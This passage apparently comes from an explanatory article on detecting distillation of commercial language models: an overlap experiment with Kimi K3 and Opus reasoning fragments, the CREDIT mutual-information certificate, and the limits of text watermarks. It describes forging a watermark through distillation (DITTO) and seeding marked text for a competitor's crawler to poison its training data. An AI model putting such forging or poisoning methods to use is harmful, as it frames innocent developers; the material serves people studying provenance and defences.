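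The researchers then measured how many one-, two- and three-word sequences Kimi's visible answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's. They used 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, half of them in science and mathematics. For each problem they drew batches of up to 100 answers and kept the closest match from each batch. As a control, they did the same with another open model, Inkling, and gave Kimi and Inkling fragments of each other's reasoning.

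| Model and source of the fragment | Subject | Overlap without fragment | Overlap with fragment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from Opus | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.000017 |
| Kimi K3, from Opus | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 | 0.000006 |
| Inkling, from Opus | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.074 |
| Inkling, from Opus | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K3, from Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.337 | 0.359 | 0.12 |
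| Kimi K3, from Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 | 0.55 |

Kimi's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. Only the two results for Kimi with Opus fragments remained significant after correction for eight comparisons. Without a fragment, Kimi's answers resembled Opus's less than Inkling's did. A few words of Opus's reasoning seem to have led Kimi to write in a style it was capable of but didn't normally use.

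Further tests supported the same conclusion. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another open model, predicted passages of Claude's and GPT-5.6's text much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

Panfilov and colleagues say that these results can't establish distillation. They used few problems, the recovered reasoning may contain errors, and they did the analysis after the providers had closed the flaw, so they couldn't collect more data. Kimi could also have learned the style from Claude's text on public websites, or from another model that had learned it from Claude. The controls make it unlikely that Kimi follows any fragment equally well, but they involve only one other source. Testing fragments from five or six other models on several hundred problems would show whether Kimi follows Opus's fragments unusually well.

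### What CREDIT certifies

When properly applied, the watermark tests guarantee a limit on how often they will wrongly identify a model as a copy, but not on how many copies they will miss. Shen's *CREDIT*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, derives limits on both for some kinds of model. The provider adds random noise to its model's embeddings. To test a suspect, it feeds both models the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, which measures how much information one embedding gives about the other. If the estimate exceeds a calculated threshold, the provider declares the suspect a copy.

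The noise limits how much information about the original can pass into a copy, which makes it possible to calculate the threshold. Shen proves upper bounds on the chance of mistaking an independent model for a copy and the chance of missing a copy. Both bounds shrink exponentially as the number of test inputs grows. More noise makes missed copies rarer but false positives slightly more common, and a noise level of 0.27 gave the best balance in the experiments.

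On standard sets of small photographs, the method in *CREDIT* (2026) separated copies from independent models perfectly, with a negligible loss of accuracy. One of the paper's two attacks was ordinary distillation. But the experiments covered only image classifiers and models of graphs, such as the structures of proteins. A chatbot returns words instead of embeddings, and the accused company would have to hand over its student model's embeddings. The certificate covers only the comparison's error rate, so it can't show who made the copy or how.

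### How a mark can accuse the wrong company

A digital signature either matches or doesn't, so it leaves no uncertainty about who signed a text, but saving only the words removes it. A watermark is part of the words, so it survives copying and pasting, and sometimes training another model on them. However, detection gives the owner a probability rather than a yes or no, and Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

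As with query monitoring, even a low error rate produces false alarms when many tests are run. At one false alarm per 1,000 tests, checking 5,000 models that were not copied would produce about five false accusations. A dishonest owner could also produce a false match by trying many keys on one competitor's model. With 1,000 keys, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. To prevent this, the owner can publish a digest of its key before the suspected model is trained, and a court can insist on that key.

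Others can also forge an owner's mark. A model trained on enough watermarked answers begins to write in the same pattern, so an attacker can use distillation to build a model that produces marked text. The October benchmark cites DITTO, a 2026 attack of this kind. A forger could post large amounts of marked text where a competitor's web crawler will find it, and the competitor's next model might then carry a trace of the mark.

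The same thing can happen without a forger, because people publish Claude's answers in blog posts, software documentation and forum replies. Sander and colleagues also point out that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot. If a company trains on this material, its model may inherit the watermark without the company ever querying Claude. A positive test shows at most that the model learned from Claude's text, so the provider still needs account records to show how the company got it.

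A provider could narrow this gap by using a separate watermark key for accounts it already suspects. Text watermarked with that key would rarely appear on the public web, so finding its trace in a model would point to those accounts or to whoever bought their logs. Claude's current watermark can't do this because Anthropic designed it to carry no information about the customer.
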